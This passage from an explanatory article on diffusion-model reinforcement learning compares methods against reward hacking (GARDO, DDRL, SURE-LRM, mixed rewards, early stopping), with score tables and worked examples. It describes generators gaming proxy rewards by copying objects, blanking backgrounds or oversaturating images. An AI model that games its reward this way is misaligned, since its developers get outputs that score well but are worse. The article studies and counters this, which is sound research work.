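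GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 training steps at the latest. This is meant to keep an outdated base model from holding back a better one. After a few such resets, the penalty no longer measures distance from the base model, so it limits how fast the generator changes but not how much it changes in total.

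GARDO's last component rewards variety. It uses DINOv3 again to measure each image's distance $d_i$ to its nearest neighbour in the group, then multiplies positive advantages by $d_i$. Negative advantages are unchanged, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual. *GARDO* describes this as amplifying the advantage of good, unusual images. But if the reported diversity of 21.84 is a percentage, the average distance between two of the base model's images is only about 0.22, and the nearest neighbour is closer still, so multiplying by $d_i$ would shrink every positive advantage, though it would shrink those of the most distinctive images least.

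The table compares GARDO with ordinary GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. None of these runs divided the advantages by the standard deviation. The OCR runs lasted 600 steps, and the GenEval runs lasted 2,000.

| Reward and method | Task score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 (OCR), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR, no penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
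| OCR, penalty on all images | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR, GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval, penalty on all images | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the reward of unpenalised training in the same number of steps and kept most of the quality that the ordinary penalty preserves. Training on GenEval still left HPSv3 below the base model's level. Without the variety component, HPSv3 fell further, to 8.61, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that penalising about 10% of the images is enough to prevent hacking. Training on OCR for 1,400 steps raised accuracy to 0.96 and lowered HPSv3 to 9.51.

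The paper also counts the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward among its "unseen" measures, although it uses both scores to choose which images to penalise. PickScore and HPSv3 are more independent checks. The paper reports no human comparison.

A uniform penalty can reduce the accuracy gained from training. In one counting test, the training prompts asked for one to nine objects and the test prompts asked for ten. The base model drew ten objects correctly 1% of the time. Training raised accuracy to 28% with no penalty, 27% with a penalty coefficient of 0.01 on all images, 9% with 0.04, and 38% with GARDO.

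*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) adjusts, during training, the penalty for moving away from the initial model. Adding this adaptive penalty to DiffusionNFT produced fewer white backgrounds while the reward stayed high.

### Holding the generator to a set of images

The ordinary penalty compares the tuned model with the base model only on noisy images that the tuned model produces. Ye and colleagues consider this the main cause of reward hacking. As training proceeds, the tuned model produces noisy images of a kind the base model rarely encountered, and the base model's predictions for them are a poor guide. Small differences at each step can also add up over a whole image. In one of their runs, with a large penalty coefficient of 0.1, the measured divergence levelled off halfway through training, but noisy textures later appeared in the images.

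Their method, data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), compares the tuned model with a fixed set of images, which can be real or made in advance by the base model. At each step, it adds noise to one of these images and asks the model to predict that noise, as in the original training. The simplified loss is

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t, t, c) - \epsilon\big\|^2 - A\,\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c).$$

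The left-hand term uses a noisy reference image $\tilde x_t$. The other term uses an image the model generated and increases the probability of the steps that produced it if the advantage $A$ is positive.

This reverses the direction of the KL divergence, which makes it more sensitive to lost variety. Suppose the base model draws four kinds of scene for a prompt, each 25% of the time, and the tuned model draws one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1%. The ordinary divergence, averaged over the tuned model's output, is 1.22. If the three rare scenes become a hundred times rarer, it rises only to 1.38, and even a complete collapse raises it only to $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. In the other direction, averaged over the base model's output, the same hundredfold change raises the divergence from 2.1 to 5.5. With a reference set full of busy streets, the penalty is likewise large for a generator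 that can no longer draw them.

Ye and colleagues prove that the best solution of their full objective has the usual form, the reference distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The proof requires transforming the reward in a particular way, but their practical algorithm omits this step, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the models they tested.

Most of the evidence for DDRL comes from video. The researchers tuned NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 video generator in two sizes, with two rewards, and tested each model with and without a starting image. Fifteen people, about half of them co-authors of the paper, cast about 9,600 votes on pairs of videos without knowing which method had made which video. DDRL beat the untuned model, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO in all 24 comparisons, by between 3.1 and 22.9 percentage points (the share of videos it won minus the share it lost). If the votes were evenly spread,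 each comparison had about 400, so a single margin of less than about seven points could be chance, but chance could not explain DDRL winning all 24.

DanceGRPO often reached a higher reward than DDRL, but voters preferred DDRL's videos. For example, with the smaller model and no starting image, DanceGRPO raised VideoAlign, one of the rewards, from 0.408 to 0.715, while DDRL reached 0.604. DDRL still won the vote by 10.5 points.

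The image experiment was smaller and used OCR accuracy as the reward, with reference images from the base model. DDRL reached 0.823, slightly below the run with an ordinary penalty (0.845) and the run without one (0.846). People preferred DDRL's images to the penalised run's by 22.1 points and to the unpenalised run's by 53.0. Both of the other models tended to simplify the scene around large, central lettering. Ye and colleagues don't report a human comparison between DDRL and the base model on this task, so the result doesn't show whether people preferred the tuned images to the base model's.

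### Scores that estimate their own reliability

GARDO needs extra scores to find unreliable rewards. In *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a single preference model to estimate its own reliability. Their model, SURE-LRM, builds on DiNa-LRM, which scores a noisy latent directly and models the score's uncertainty as depending only on the noise level. SURE-LRM adds an uncertainty estimate for each image.

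It predicts a mean score $\mu$ and a variance $V$ for each image, and the probability that people prefer image 1 to image 2 is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{V_1 + V_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. With a lead of 1 and a total variance of 1, the prediction is 84%. With a total variance of 4, it is 69%. No annotator has to say how sure they are. When the model ranks a pair wrongly, a larger variance softens the mistake and reduces the loss, and when it ranks a pair correctly, a smaller variance does. An extra term keeps the model from calling everything uncertain.

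The generator's training gives more weight to images with a lower variance than others at the same denoising step. Suppose two images have variances of 0.25 and 1. Their reliabilities, $1/\sqrt{V}$, are 2 and 1, and the average is 1.5. The first image is above the average and gets a bonus, up to a cap. The second keeps a minimum weight, which developers can set to zero.

SURE-LRM matched human preferences on 79.4% of 2,000 pairs, and on 90.1% of the half with the lowest variance. The model had been trained on these pairs, as Li and colleagues point out, so the results are weak evidence of its accuracy on new images. When they trained a generator with DiNa-LRM as the reward, that reward kept rising after the HPSv3 score had begun to fall. With SURE-LRM, the two scores rose together for longer.

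On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, held-out PickScore rose from 22.40 to 22.61 with DiNa-LRM and to 22.73 with SURE-LRM. On FLUX.1-dev, the two scores were almost equal, at 22.47 and 22.49.

A variance learned from human choices can identify pairs that are hard to judge, but it is much less likely to identify a bias that the annotators shared. If they consistently preferred vivid colour, the model can give an oversaturated image too high a score with low variance, and the weighting would then favour that image. GARDO has the same weakness whenever its two extra scores reward the same features as the proxy. Li and colleagues leave open how reliable the variance is on images unlike the training data, and reward hacking pushes a generator towards such images.

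### Adding scores together

Developers can also train on several scores at once, which helps when one score penalises what another overrates. In this invented example, both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Image | GenEval | Preference score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four giraffes on a savanna, one missed by the detector | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.55 |
| Four copied giraffes on a blank background | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
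| Tennis player with a normal racket | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Tennis player with a bent racket and vivid colours | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.70 |

The image with the blank background would score higher on GenEval alone, while the one with the savanna has the higher sum. But neither score measures the racket's shape, so the image with the bent racket still gets the higher sum.

In the earlier model of quality and error, averaging two scores helps less when their errors are more correlated. If the errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the average has an error variance of $\sigma_e^2(1+\rho)/2$. For a group of similar images with $\sigma_q = 0.5$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, real quality accounts for 20% of the top image's lead under a single score. Averaging two scores raises this to 33% if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 24% if the correlation is 0.6, and not at all if the errors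 are identical. It is therefore better to combine HPS with a detector than with PickScore. Even so, when Hong and colleagues combined HPS with a detector, malformed objects remained, and the extra reward that helped was based on a direct question about such artifacts.

A summed reward can also rise while one of its component scores falls. VideoAlign averages three grades, and in the DanceGRPO run above, motion rose from −0.45 to 0.16 and visual quality from −0.01 to 0.49, while the match with the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50. Ye and colleagues treat such a trade-off as a sign of hacking. All three grades rose with DDRL.

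Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIP, HPS v2.1 and GenEval with equal weights. Their method predicts each score separately because the scores have different scales.

| Method and training reward | CLIP | HPS v2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.201 |
| GRPO, each score alone | 0.301 | 0.360 | 0.962 |
| GRPO, all three | 0.280 | 0.339 | 0.771 |
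| Liang and colleagues, each score alone | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.976 |
| Liang and colleagues, all three | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.924 |

Every score rose less in the mixture than when it was the only training reward, and GRPO lost the most on GenEval. All three scores were training rewards, so the table shows how much mixing reduced their gains but not how it benefited the images.

The evidence for the benefit is a set of sample images, in which adding HPS to GenEval brought back backgrounds and more natural compositions while keeping the requested objects. Liang and colleagues report that this delayed hacking and made it milder, but that shortcuts can still dominate if training continues long enough. The software attaches one type of reward to each prompt, so HPS may never have scored the images made for GenEval prompts. It would then have affected them only through the shared weights.

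*GARDO* tested a reward made up of 80% OCR accuracy, 10% aesthetic predictor and 10% ImageReward, without a penalty. OCR accuracy rose considerably more slowly than with the paper's own method, which uses the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward only to decide which images to penalise. The comparison covers only speed, so the mixed reward may still have produced good images.

### Choosing when to stop

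Liang and colleagues added a second reward and still recommend early stopping. Ye and colleagues cut their training from 256 to 128 iterations because the rival methods became worse than the base model. Choosing when to stop requires a measurement besides the reward.

A practical routine is to save the model at regular intervals and generate images from each saved version with the same prompts and seeds. The prompts should be ordinary, because GenEval-style prompts don't reveal lost backgrounds. The held-out measures should have different weaknesses from the reward. When the reward is GenEval or OCR accuracy, preference scores and DeQA are useful. When the reward is a preference score, it is better to check individual requirements, including the requested style, and to measure how much images vary across seeds.

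Ye and colleagues suggest some warning signs that take less effort to check, though they say they have no reliable automatic test. One is a rise in the model's error when it removes noise from a fixed set of images. In their experiments, the outputs were mostly hacked when this error had risen by more than 10%, but developers would need to check that threshold on their own generator. The error is also a weaker signal for a model trained with DDRL, which trains the model to keep it low. Ye and colleagues also watch for a steep rise in the reward and a sharp fall in its standard deviation.

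It is best to set the limits before training, because a high reward makes small losses easy to excuse. Suppose a developer running the penalised DiffusionNFT experiment had decided to reject any version whose PickScore fell below the base model's. The version at step 400 would pass and the one at step 1,200 would fail. If the rule also covered the aesthetic score or diversity, both would fail, even though GenEval had risen only to 0.72 by step 400. The developer would then have to stop earlier or change the training, for example with a different penalty or reward. It makes sense to compare penalty strengths at equal rewards instead of equal numbers of steps, since a strongly penalised run looks safer at any given step partly because it has learned less.

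Choosing among saved versions of a model is also a form of optimisation. If a developer keeps the version with the highest PickScore out of 20, that score probably overstates its quality somewhat, just as the best-scoring of 16 images is usually not as good as its score suggests. The final check should use a measure that played no part in the choice, preferably a blind comparison with the base model, judged by people. With 100 independent comparisons and no ties, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and 400 comparisons reduce it to about five.
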